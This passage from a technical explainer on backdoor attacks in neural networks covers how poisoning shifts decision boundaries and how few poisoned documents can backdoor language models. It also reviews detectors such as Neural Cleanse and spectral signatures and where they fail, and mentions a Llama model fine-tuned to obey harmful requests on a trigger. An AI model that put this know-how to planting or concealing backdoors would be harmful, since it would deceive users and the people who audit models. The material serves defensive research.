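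It is difficult to measure how much room a particular network has for a backdoor. Saha and colleagues' two-class AlexNet experiments had 4,096 features and 1,600 clean training images. Those images span at most 1,600 dimensions, so they don't constrain the weights in at least 2,496 others. New photographs can vary in those other dimensions, so a backdoor that uses them might affect some new photographs even if it affects no training image.

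#### Cases with no room

Some models have no spare capacity. Manoj and Blum consider a linear classifier whose boundary passes through a fixed point, with ordinary data filling the whole space around it. Any turn of the boundary mislabels some ordinary inputs, so the capacity is zero and no backdoor can satisfy their conditions. A more flexible classifier can have spare capacity even when the data leave no gaps. For example, a classifier that divides a line into intervals with alternating labels can label a single point differently from the points around it if it can use more intervals than the task needs.

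Limiting the size of the weights also leaves less room for a backdoor. In the two-feature example, suppose training requires every correct score to be at least 1 in size. The clean classifier meets this with weights (1, 0), which have length 1. Fitting the poisoned example as well requires weights (1, 1), which have length √2. A learner that allows only weights of length 1 or less can't do this, so the poisoned example remains a training error. Manoj and Blum proved a general result of this kind for triggers no longer than the clean data's margin. Their result assumes that the size this margin should have is known in advance, and real training usually limits weights less strictly.

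The backdoor task and the normal task may be separate in a trained network's weights as well as in its features. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier research that found the gradients of the two tasks to be nearly at right angles, so a training step for one has little effect on the other. The paper also proves that a single poisoned example with a strong enough trigger can create a backdoor in linear models and ReLU networks, with only a limited effect on clean data. However, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) refers to attacks in which this separation is weak, so a backdoor does not seem to require it.

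#### A constant number of poisoned documents

In Manoj and Blum's theory, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the complexity of the model class and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean examples. The poisoned share of the data can therefore become vanishingly small as the data set grows.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar result in language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by random text. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Attacks with 250 documents succeeded at every size, whereas attacks with 100 did not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model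 and 0.00016% for the largest.

Seddik and Seddik present their π^(−1/4) rule as the theoretical counterpart of this result. The rule makes the result less surprising but does not predict it. With more than 20 times as much clean text, the same number of poisoned documents makes up less than a twentieth of the original share, so under the rule the trigger would have to be about twice as strong (20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1). With fixed features, it would have to be 4.5 times as strong. But Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger throughout, and it worked about equally well.

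Manoj and Blum's prediction is closer to what happened, but their proof assumes that the model fits every training example, which language models do not do when they learn from billions of words. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of consecutive updates on poisoned data, which would make the number of poisoned examples matter more than their share of the training data. In their smaller experiments, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each training step contained more of them. They have not tested this idea further.

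### When do ordinary inputs activate the backdoor?

Nothing in the geometric account requires that an attacker put the trigger there. An ordinary image whose features have a large component along the trigger direction will activate the backdoor too. The two-feature example with σ = 0.1 predicts how often this happens to source-class images with a natural pattern that partly resembles the trigger:

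| Shift as a share of the full trigger's | Source images misclassified |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 89% |
| 100% | 99.2% |

The checkerboard experiments found such a graded response to the trigger itself. Networks trained on a very faint pattern, with changes of 4 out of 255, misclassified 37% of test images at that strength and 96% at a strength of 10. A faint resemblance to the trigger might therefore be enough to affect some images, particularly those already close to the boundary.

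A detector can have high clean accuracy even if some ordinary inputs activate its backdoor. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary stop signs has a yellow sticker that fully activates the backdoor. If the detector misreads all of these signs, its accuracy on ordinary stop signs falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. "Silent on ordinary inputs" therefore means that such inputs are rare in a particular test set. The same detector could make many more errors in a city where people often put yellow stickers on signs.

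Natural lookalikes of the trigger in the training data make a backdoor harder to create. In the example, a stop sign with a natural yellow sticker would be at about (−1, 2) and correctly have the source label. The poisoned example is at the same point with the target label, so no classifier can fit both. If lookalikes are common, the model either ignores the trigger or misclassifies many ordinary images. If they are absent from the training data but common in use, this conflict would not arise, and they would activate the backdoor by accident.

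Souly and colleagues measured how precisely a backdoor responds to its trigger. In one experiment, the trigger made a language model switch from English to German. They also tried phrases that looked similar to the trigger but were different, and the model rarely switched. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger: it still refused almost all requests with a lookalike phrase. These backdoors were more selective than the linear example would suggest, though a phrase that looks similar to a person is not necessarily close to the trigger in the model's feature space. The tests also used lookalikes chosen by the researchers, so they don't reveal how often such phrases occur in normal use. (Searching a model for substitute triggers is a different problem from meeting one by chance.)

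#### Triggers that look like evidence for a class

Silence also depends on the angle between the trigger direction and the class evidence. If the trigger pushes source images towards the target class, even a clean classifier will misclassify some of them. In the model of Seddik and Seddik, the attack success rate without any poisoned data is

Φ(−S − αTρ)

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the trigger and the evidence for the source class, after rescaling the data to have equal variation in all directions. With S = 1.5 and αT = 2, a trigger at right angles to the class evidence has a success rate of 6.7%, the same as the clean error rate. At ρ = −0.5 it is 31%, and at ρ = −1 it is 69%. Seddik and Seddik do not count this as a backdoor, because the pattern works on a model that nobody has poisoned.

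A trigger that moves source images away from the target class makes them look even more like the source class. In the two-feature example, it would move them from (−1, 0) to (−3, 0). The attacker then wants the target label at a = −3 and a = 1 but the source label at a = −1. No straight boundary can produce these labels, so a linear classifier that fits the poisoned examples will misclassify ordinary images.

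In the simulation of Wang and colleagues, a more flexible classifier also made more errors on ordinary inputs when the trigger pointed from the target class towards the other class.

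## What does a backdoored model's decision boundary look like?

Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary ordinary images fall. The boundary can move a long way elsewhere without affecting clean accuracy, so researchers who want to see what a backdoor changes have to probe the space between and beyond ordinary images. They can sample only a tiny part of that space. Even a CIFAR-10 image, with 32 × 32 pixels and three color channels, has 3,072 values, so a grid with two points along each axis would have 2³⁰⁷² points.

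### How to probe a boundary in thousands of dimensions

One method is to plot a flat slice of input space. Any three images define a plane. A researcher lays a grid over it, turns each grid point back into an image, and colours the point according to the label the classifier returns. This doesn't require access to the network's weights, but it shows only two of the 3,072 dimensions. If the plane's orientation is unrelated to the trigger, the plane contains on average 2/3,072 of the trigger's squared length, or less than 0.1%, so it almost never passes through the triggered images.

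Another method is to add random noise to an image many times and count the labels. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, turn the counts into a single number:

W = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here pₖ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to class k. W is 0 if every copy gets the same label and log 10 ≈ 2.3 if the copies are spread evenly over ten classes.

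Random noise rarely moves an image across a decision boundary that is close in only a few directions. Noise with standard deviation σ at each of 3,072 pixel values has a total length of about 55σ, but it moves the image by only about σ in any particular direction. If the boundary is flat and 3σ away, the noise is typically 18 times as long as that distance, yet it carries the image across only about once in 740 tries. An image can therefore look stable under noise even though a well-chosen change of the same size would easily alter its label.

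Researchers search for such changes by following the network's gradients towards a chosen class while trying to keep the change as small as possible. The search can stop at a local optimum, so its result is an upper bound on the distance to that class. A short distance does not prove that a network has a backdoor, because clean networks have adversarial examples too.

### Unusually short routes to the target class

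Neural Cleanse, a 2019 detection method, applies this kind of search to each class in turn. Grosse and colleagues describe it as looking for the smallest pattern that makes the network give one fixed label to every image in a set. With a backdoor, an unusually small pattern should be enough to produce the target label, so the method flags a class whose pattern is much smaller than the other classes' patterns.

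The two-feature example shows why poisoning might shorten only the route into the target class. Poisoning rotated the boundary from a = 0 to a + b = 0, which reduced the distance from a clean source image at (−1, 0) to the target side from 1 to 0.71. In many networks, including the ResNets in these studies, the features just before the final layer cannot be negative. If b cannot fall below 0, a clean target image at (1, 0) is still a distance of 1 from the source side.

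In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared Neural Cleanse with their own method. For each of four combinations of image dataset and network, they trained 20 clean models and 20 models for each of seven backdoor attacks. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

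Neural Cleanse scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on BadNets, depending on the combination. Its average over all seven attacks ranged from 0.77 to 0.89, and its lowest score for a single attack was 0.54. Su and colleagues attribute some of its failures to its search finding a supposed trigger in a clean model.

The score also fell from 0.88 with a single target to 0.44 when the BadNets attacker gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own target class. That makes sense because the method compares classes with one another, and if there is a shortcut to every class, none stands out. But Su and colleagues trained only ten models for each such arrangement, so these scores are rough.

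### Stable predictions around triggered images

Grosse and colleagues found that a triggered source image lies far from the decision boundary, even though it differs from an ordinary source image in only a few pixels. A little noise therefore rarely returns it to its original class.

The experiments used small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, all with backdoors that worked about 99% of the time. Each test image had 250 noisy copies. The label hardly ever changed among copies of images with an active trigger, and W was close to 0. Labels varied much more when the same kind of images had no trigger, or had a pattern the network had not seen in training.

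Backdoors with higher attack success gave more stable predictions, as measured by lower W. The correlation between attack success and W was −0.77 across 17 CIFAR-10 networks and −0.58 across 79 combinations of trigger and target class on Fashion-MNIST. Grosse and colleagues also built a statistical test on W, which distinguished active triggers from patterns the network had not learned with an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST.

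The trigger apparently pushes an image well past the boundary, so moderate noise rarely brings it back. However, Grosse and colleagues deliberately stopped training the CIFAR-10 networks early, at about 60% clean accuracy. Many ordinary images must have been close to a boundary in such weak classifiers, which probably exaggerates the contrast between ordinary and triggered images. The Fashion-MNIST networks showed the same effect at about 90% accuracy.

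Predictions can also be stable under noise without a backdoor. The researchers ran Neural Cleanse on clean and backdoored networks and added the patterns it found to test images. Their test flagged all these patterns as backdoors, including those from clean networks. The patterns also sent all the training images to the chosen class. Universal perturbations, which need not lead to a single class, did not have this effect. On CIFAR-10, the noise measure varied more around them than around ordinary images. So stability seems to accompany any pattern that pushes images strongly towards one class, whether the network learned it from poisoned data or someone found it afterwards.

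### Enlarged target regions in slices

Su and colleagues' own method slices the input space along 20 planes per model, each through three clean images, and evaluates the model at 100 × 100 points on each plane. In clean models, the labels of the three images covered a large part of the plane. In most backdoored models, these areas were smaller and the target class surrounded them. In some backdoored CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 models, the target class covered 80% to 90% of the plane on average.

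The share of the map that kept the three images' own labels was enough to pick out most backdoored models:

| Image collection and network | Neural Cleanse: average AUROC (worst attack) | Slices: average AUROC (worst attack) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.77 (0.54) | 0.89 (0.75) |
| Traffic signs, MobileNet | 0.89 (0.66) | 0.98 (0.90) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.87 (0.70) | 0.98 (0.90) |
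| ImageNet-10, vision transformer | 0.87 (0.68) | 0.94 (0.88) |

The effect was stronger when the attacker poisoned more of the training data. Detection was worse with 1% of the data poisoned than with the 10% used in the main tests. None of the seven attacks was a hidden-trigger attack.

Two other attacks, WaNet and Blended, did not fit the pattern. WaNet, whose trigger slightly warps the whole image, produced larger areas around the clean images than a clean model has. A version of the method that measures how evenly the labels share the map failed to detect Blended, which lays a faint picture over the image. Su and colleagues suggest that WaNet makes the network more robust on clean images and that Blended creates no shortcut. Backdoored models therefore often have an enlarged target region, but a backdoor does not require one.

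#### How can the region grow while clean accuracy stays the same?

The maps measure area, whereas clean accuracy is calculated over images, and most of the mapped area contains hardly any images. Su and colleagues extended each axis by a factor of five in both directions. If that factor is relative to the rectangle around the three clean images, the map is 11 times as wide and 11 times as high as the rectangle. The triangle between the images takes up at most 1/242 of such a map, or about 0.4%.

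Even the points inside the triangle are blends of three photographs. A point far outside it may be one photograph plus five times the difference between two others, which gives pixel values that no photograph can have. The target class can expand to cover nearly all of this area without changing the label of any test image.

Su and colleagues think that the target class takes over because the backdoor has created shortcuts to it. The two-feature example suggests how this could happen. If ordinary images have trigger evidence b close to 0 and b cannot be negative, an unfamiliar input can only raise b, which favours the target class. The clean classifier gives b no weight, so raising it would not favour any class. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the maps.

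The target class is also not usually the nearest wrong class to an ordinary image. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes that would make backdoored CIFAR-10 networks assign an image to any wrong class. The target class was among the least common results. In a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor, only 1% of the altered images received the target label.

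This is consistent with the slices, which cover much larger distances, and with Neural Cleanse, which looks for one pattern that works on all images. A photograph of a cat may be closest to the "dog" region and a photograph of a truck closest to the "car" region, while the smallest single change that moves both into the same class moves them into the target class.

### Measuring the trigger direction

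Abad and colleagues measured the trigger direction inside the network, whereas earlier experiments inferred it from the success of an attack. They took test images that a backdoored network classified correctly and added the known trigger to each. For both versions of each image, they recorded the feature vector, which consists of the 512 activations just before the final layer. They then subtracted the average feature vector of the clean images from that of the triggered images and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a vector u.

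Moving an image's features by a distance s along u changes the score of class k by

s × (wₖ · u)

Abad and colleagues report that wₖ · u was large and positive for the target class and small for all the others. The shift therefore raises the target score and leaves the other scores nearly unchanged.

They tested the direction on 100 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. They didn't add a trigger to the images, but moved their feature vectors along u and let the final layer classify the results:

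| Distance moved, as a share of the trigger's own shift | Average probability of the target class |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 7% |
| 0.6 | about 90% |
| 1 | nearly 100% |

Every image moved in the same average direction, and the trigger's other effects on individual images played no part. This supports the earlier explanation that a backdoor generalises to new photographs mainly because the trigger shifts all images in a common direction. The full trigger also moves images further than necessary, which would explain the stability that Grosse and colleagues observed.

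As the linear account predicts, the images differed a good deal between 0.3 and 0.7 of the full shift, where some had already changed class and others had not.

The experiment by Abad and colleagues shows that u leads to the target class, but not how much of u is specific to the backdoor. A good trigger makes the network treat an image as a member of the target class, so u may point partly towards the ordinary images of that class. In Granziol's plots, triggered images did move close to those ordinary images. Even in a clean network, moving an image's features towards the average for a class would raise that class's score. Abad and colleagues did not compare u with the direction towards the target class's average.

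They measured u only in two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Su and colleagues also took slices through the input space of a vision transformer and found an enlarged target region, but these slices can't show whether triggered images share a direction in feature space. Neither study tested language models.

### Do substitute triggers use the same backdoor?

The final layer responds to a shift along u no matter which pixels caused it. Since feature collisions are possible, other pixel changes should be able to produce the same shift. Abad and colleagues call such changes alternative triggers. If they exist, training a network to ignore the known trigger may leave the backdoor in place.

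To look for them, they extended an ordinary search for adversarial examples with a reward for moving the features along u. They then applied it to networks that had undergone a repair. One repair method, BAN, retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and another, NAD, retrains it to imitate a clean network's internal activity. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%:

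| Original backdoor | Known trigger after BAN | Substitute after BAN | Known trigger after NAD | Substitute after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| WaNet | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Blended | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Input-Aware (a different pattern for each image) | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of over 90% for substitutes after a defence, which is higher than any figure in this table. Rates above 90% appear in a different experiment, where the researchers tried to remove the substitutes rather than the original trigger. They retrained networks on images with substitute triggers and correct labels, then searched for new substitutes. With the largest pixel changes they allowed, 32 out of 255, the new substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time in 20 of 24 combinations of image collection, network and attack.

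#### The missing control

A high success rate does not show that the substitutes use the backdoor. The search computes a separate change for each image, as an ordinary search for adversarial examples does. Sabour and colleagues had changed almost all of their test photographs so that an unpoisoned network assigned them to an intended class.

Abad and colleagues tested clean networks with the original triggers, which succeeded at about chance rate, so poisoning caused the response to those triggers. But they didn't run the search for substitute triggers on clean networks. If that search succeeded 80% of the time, most of the success after BAN would be ordinary adversarial vulnerability, and the repair might have removed the backdoor completely.

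The paper's theory does not settle the question, because it defines the "backdoor region" as all feature vectors that the final layer assigns to the target class. Every clean classifier has such a region for every class. By this definition, any adversarial example classified as the target class is in the backdoor region, so the existence of alternative triggers is unsurprising.

The results make it doubtful that rewarding movement along u separates the two explanations, as it was meant to. For ResNet-18, the paper reports both the guided search and a plain search for the target class in twelve combinations of dataset and attack. At the largest pixel changes, the plain search did at least as well in all twelve. The guided changes were better aligned with u, which is expected because the guided search rewards alignment. But if u points partly towards ordinary target-class images, an adversarial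 example would align with it too.

#### Patches that fail on clean models

*Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, by Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), offers better evidence because it includes clean models. The researchers assumed access to a classifier but not to its trigger or training data. They produced exaggerated adversarial images, in which a person could often see a conspicuous patch of colour. They then used that patch as a trigger on other photographs, so one patch had to work on many images.

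They tried this on ImageNet classifiers with backdoors from three of the attacks described earlier. With five classes, the success rates were:

| Attack | Original trigger | Substitute patch | Patch cut out at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 73% | 89% | 11% |
| Hidden-trigger | 75% | 82% | 14% |
| Label-consistent | 59% | 68% | 18% |

The BadNets figure for the substitute trigger comes from the best of several patches, so the comparison with the original trigger overstates how well substitutes work. Still, a substitute worked on the hidden-trigger model even though no training image had contained the original trigger. Training could change only that model's final layer, so the poisoned examples could have changed only the weights on existing features, and any patch that excites those features will trigger the backdoor.

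On clean classifiers, patches made the same way caused few errors. Sun and colleagues also ran a user study with 50 classifiers from TrojAI, a benchmark that mixes clean and poisoned models. Five people who were new to backdoors used the method without knowing which models were poisoned. Their patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones, and the participants correctly identified 89% of the models as poisoned or clean. Most of the difference in patch success must come from the poisoning, since the procedure was the same for both kinds of model.

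Some of the substitutes may have been rough imitations of the original trigger, because the patches of colour in the adversarial images mostly resembled the trigger's colours. But in another test, where the trigger was a black-and-white pattern chosen to blend in with pictures of pandas, the substitutes looked like noise, quite unlike the trigger. The better one succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the original.

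However, Neural Cleanse found patterns in Grosse and colleagues' clean networks that sent every training image to one class, so clean networks evidently have shared routes to a class too. The user study's results may differ because it used small patches that people picked by eye, and a clean network may need a larger or more carefully optimised pattern. If so, a backdoor makes such routes much easier to find but is not their only source.

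### Can a few points in a sparse region move the boundary?

In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how a handful of poisoned examples could move the boundary during training. They propose that the feature space between two classes contains few ordinary images, so little holds the boundary in place there. A few points in this gap with the attacker's label could then pull the boundary across it.

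Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average feature vectors of two classes. The gap consists of the feature vectors z for which

|(z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ ε

This is a thin band around the plane halfway between the two averages. Suppose the attacker places k poisoned examples in the band, all labelled as the target class, among N training examples. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability that a point in the band is not classified as the target class falls exponentially with k, while clean accuracy drops by at most an amount proportional to k/N.

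The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The final layer is linear, and features and gradients have a limited size.
- The training loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum.
- Each poisoned example changes the weights independently of the others and on average pushes the boundary the right way.
- The share of clean images within a small distance of the boundary is at most proportional to that distance.

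Training only a final layer with weight decay satisfies the convexity assumption, but training a whole deep network does not. The independence assumption is doubtful in both cases, because once the model has fitted a few poisoned examples, similar ones produce smaller gradients and change the model less.

In the two-feature example, the backdoor preserves clean accuracy only if the gap between the classes is nearly empty. With clean images at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the widest-margin boundary is a = 0. Adding one example at (−0.2, 0) with the target label moves it to a = −0.6. The new boundary mislabels about 3 in 100,000 source images if the class evidence of ordinary images has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 16% if the standard deviation is 0.4. The proof has the same limitation. A push strong enough to capture the whole band could also change the label of clean images up to about twice as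 far from the boundary as the band's edge, so the proof guarantees a small loss only if few clean images are in that region.

The bound on the probability of failure also shrinks slowly, even though it is exponential. It has the form e^(−ck), where k is the number of poisoned examples, and the assumptions imply that c is at most 1/8. Even with c = 1/8, it takes 24 poisoned examples to guarantee a 95% chance of success. Feng and colleagues report that five to ten were enough in their experiments, so the bound is much too loose to explain that figure.

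The researchers state that clean accuracy drops by less than 0.5%, but their measurements are mixed. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, it stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the clean model's when the attacker had similar data, but the same kinds of network lost between 2.2 and 7.6 points on TinyImageNet. The larger loss may be because TinyImageNet's 200 classes have less empty space between them, although vision transformers lost at most 1.5 points on the same images. Some of the loss may also come from differences in how the researchers trained the clean and poisoned networks. The poisoning rate of 0.01% is only about ten of the 100,000 training images, and it would be surprising if ten images alone lowered a network's accuracy by 5 points or more.

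## Can the poison be seen as a separate group in feature space?

Accuracy on ordinary images does not reveal a dormant backdoor, so many defenders examine feature vectors instead. Most of their methods rely on the assumption that the training examples labelled as the target class form two distinct groups, clean examples that have the label because of what they show and poisoned examples that have it because of the attacker. If the network represents the two groups differently, a defender can find the smaller, poisoned group, delete it and retrain the network.

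### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this assumption into a procedure:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each class, collect the feature vectors of the images with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction v along which these vectors vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along v.
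5. Delete the images with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the poisoned share of a class, and the procedure deletes 1.5 times that limit from every class's training examples.

It works if v points from the clean group to the poisoned one. Let ε be the poisoned share and Δ the difference between the two groups' average feature vectors. The variance along Δ is then the ordinary variance within the groups plus

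ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

When this extra term is large enough, it determines v. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can tell the groups apart if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 10% of the class poisoned, the averages have to be 7.7σ apart. With 5% it is 11σ, and with 1% it is 24.5σ.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-feature example, clean target images are at (1, 0) and poisoned examples are at (−1, 2), about 2.8 units away. If both features have a standard deviation of 0.4 and 10% of the class is poisoned, the condition fails because it requires a distance of 3.1 units. But the variance is 0.16 + 0.09 × 8 = 0.88 along the line between the groups and only 0.16 at right angles to it. So v still points from one group to the other, and the groups are about seven standard deviations apart along it.

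If we add a third feature, such as background brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both groups, its variance is 0.36. With 10% poison, the variance along the line between the groups is still larger than that, so v does not change. With 1% poison, the variance along that line falls to 0.24, and v points along the brightness axis, where the groups do not differ. The scores then no longer separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones, even though the groups are as far apart as before.

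The original experiments used visible triggers and wrong labels. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, with a single pixel, a small X or a small L as the trigger. The procedure removed every poisoned image in 9 of their 16 main tests. It did worst on planes marked with one grey pixel and labelled "bird", missing 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's in all 16 tests. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to increase the natural variation, and the procedure still removed all the poisoned images with that label.

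It did not work on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues think that training is what separates the groups: the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so the network learns to amplify it. That explanation only applies to a network whose features have been shaped by the poisoned data. (Researchers are still adjusting the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.)

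### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also trained a network on the suspect data and compared feature vectors within each class. They reduced each vector to ten numbers and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the class into two groups. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, this sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on a set of traffic signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature.

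The algorithm returns two groups even when a class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect group and have it classify that group. The new network gave most clean images the label they already had, but it gave a different label to most of the stop signs that had a sticker and were labeled "speed limit".

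This check depends on poisoned examples being mislabeled. A poisoned example from a hidden-trigger attack looks like the target class, so a network trained from scratch without that example would probably predict the label it already has. A new final layer on the feature extractor the attacker used would be more likely to classify it as the source class.

Chen and colleagues suggest that clustering works because poisoned examples resemble their source class, and in one of their plots the poisoned digits lie close to clean digits of the source classes. The hidden-trigger attack is similarly designed to place poisoned examples near triggered source images. If that explanation is right, the attack's poisoned examples should be easy to separate from the rest of the target class.

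### The hidden-trigger test

Saha and colleagues ran spectral signatures on their own poisoned data. For each of ten class pairs, the target class contained 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. They made detection easier by telling the defender which class was poisoned, and flagged the 135 images with the highest scores.

| Number of class pairs | Poisoned images flagged (of 100) | Clean images flagged (of 800) |
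|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 135 |
| 1 | 8 | 127 |
| 1 | 55 | 80 |

They explain this by saying that poisoned and clean target images were not well separated, citing their two-dimensional plot of the features. But that is hard to reconcile with the attack's success, because a final layer could not learn anything about the trigger from poisoned examples if their features did not differ at all from those of clean target images.

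The frozen extractor is part of the answer. The paper does not specify which layer the test used, but if it was the one just before the final layer, training could not have amplified the trigger, and Tran and colleagues consider that amplification essential.

Whether the poison looks like a separate group also depends on the axes. The plot's horizontal axis reflects the classifier's score, so the attacker wants poisoned and clean target images to overlap along it. The vertical axis is based on the line between the two class averages. The spectral test uses a third axis, v, which depends on how the target class varies.

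The table shows that flagging caught no poisoned images in eight pairs. If the poisoned images had been mixed in with the clean ones along v, flagging 135 of 900 would have caught about 15 of them, and the probability of catching none in a given pair would be less than one in ten million. So in those eight pairs the poisoned images must have been bunched near the average along v, while the clean images were more spread out. This happens in the three-feature example when the brightness axis dominates, provided that the poisoned images vary less in brightness than the clean ones. Poisoned images bunched this way can still be well separated from the clean ones along another axis.

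Loose collisions could produce the same result if the poisoned examples had moved only part of the way towards the triggered source images. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it would help to compare the distance between the group averages in all 4,096 dimensions with the spread of each group.

Axes chosen with knowledge of the trigger can show the poison as a separate group. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) plotted the features of networks with six kinds of backdoor. Two axes followed the main variation in clean data, and the third measured the activation of the neurons most closely tied to the trigger. Most triggered images had similar values on the third axis and so formed a flat sheet, while clean images did not. But identifying those neurons required triggered images, which a defender doesn't have. A good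 choice of axis also doesn't guarantee separation for every backdoor, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* notes that separation can be poor when the trigger is subtle.

### Comparing a label with its neighbours

Spectral signatures and activation clustering compare images within one class. Comparing images across classes can also help reveal a feature collision, because the poisoned example has a different label from many of its neighbours in feature space.

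Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this mismatch in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. They deleted each training image whose label was not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. In the two-feature example, the poisoned example at (−1, 2) is 2 units from the clean source images and 2.8 from the clean target images, so its clean neighbours mostly have the source label. Other poisoned examples, which have the target label, may be closer still. The researchers therefore recommend making k more than twice the number of poisoned examples, so that these can't form a majority.

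They tested it against the attack of Shafahi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, using 16 sets of 50 poisoned images that had all succeeded against an undefended network. With k = 5,000, the method removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones, and none of the attacks then worked. Deleting the images farthest from their class average removed only 395 of the 800. Against the attack of Zhu and colleagues, which surrounds the chosen image with poisoned examples, the neighbour method again removed nearly all the poison, but it also removed 4.3% of the clean images.

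The results also depend on which network supplies the features. In the first of these tests, Peri and colleagues trained that network only on clean data, so the collisions were intact when they looked for them. If they had first trained all its layers on the poisoned images, some of those images might have moved back among images with the same label, as the single poisoned frog of Shafahi and colleagues did, and the mismatch would have disappeared. Spectral signatures, by contrast, need a network that has already learned from the poison, so a defender who applies a sound method to the wrong network can miss poisoned examples.

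Both attacks aim at one known image. A hidden-trigger attack might be harder to catch this way, because the images closest to its poisoned examples are triggered source images, which the training data don't contain. If the trigger shifted features by 8 units instead of 2, the poisoned example would be 8 units from the clean source images and 8.2 from the clean target images. With realistic scatter, its nearest clean neighbours could come from either class.

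### Inspecting a finished network

Someone who downloads a trained network usually has no training images to sort. Detectors for this situation, such as Neural Cleanse, look for a class that stands out from the others. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) point out in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that a class with very distinctive natural features can stand out even in a clean network, or keep the target class from standing out in a backdoored one.

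Their remedy is to suppress the features that ordinary images of a class have in common and measure what is left. Suppose a linear classifier's weights for each class are a weighted sum of the feature vectors of its training images, as in some common training methods. In the two-feature example, the source class could have the weights (−1, 0). The target class could have

(1, 0) + ½ × (−1, 2) = (0.5, 1)

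where the second term comes from the poisoned example. A simple detector looks for the feature vector of length 1 that gives each class its highest score. The results are 1 for the source class and 1.12 for the target class, which would hardly attract attention. If the detector considers only vectors at right angles to the class's own clean images, the results are 0 and 1.

In a deep network, the researchers replace the strict right angle with a penalty for resembling the class's clean images, of which they need about ten per class. They added this penalty to several existing detectors. The best results came from MMBD, which searches for an input that raises one class's score as far as possible above the others. The table shows how often it was right on CIFAR-10 networks, which for a backdoored network includes naming the correct target class:

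| Network | Source images from any class: MMBD | With the penalty | Source images from one class: MMBD | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82% | 92% | 66% | 96% |
| Label-consistent | 30% | 76% | not reported | not reported |
| WaNet | 90% | 88% | 0% | 20% |
| Input-Aware | 76% | 84% | 10% | 48% |
| Clean | 86% | 96% | 86% | 96% |

Each figure comes from only ten networks, with five runs of the detector on each. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by poisoning as little data as they could while keeping the attacks effective, so older detection rates are hard to compare with these. For example, another detector, UNICORN, had a published score of 95% on BadNets with 5% of the data poisoned, but scored 54% here with 0.1% poisoned.

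The method assumes that trigger features and class features are separable. To check this, the researchers used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog", and detection stayed at 90% or higher. They tested 13 established attacks, but not the hidden-trigger attack. This type of detector looks for the backdoor's effect on the finished weights, so it doesn't need the poisoned training images to form a group. The failure of spectral signatures therefore doesn't predict how well it would work.

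### Can any test be certain?

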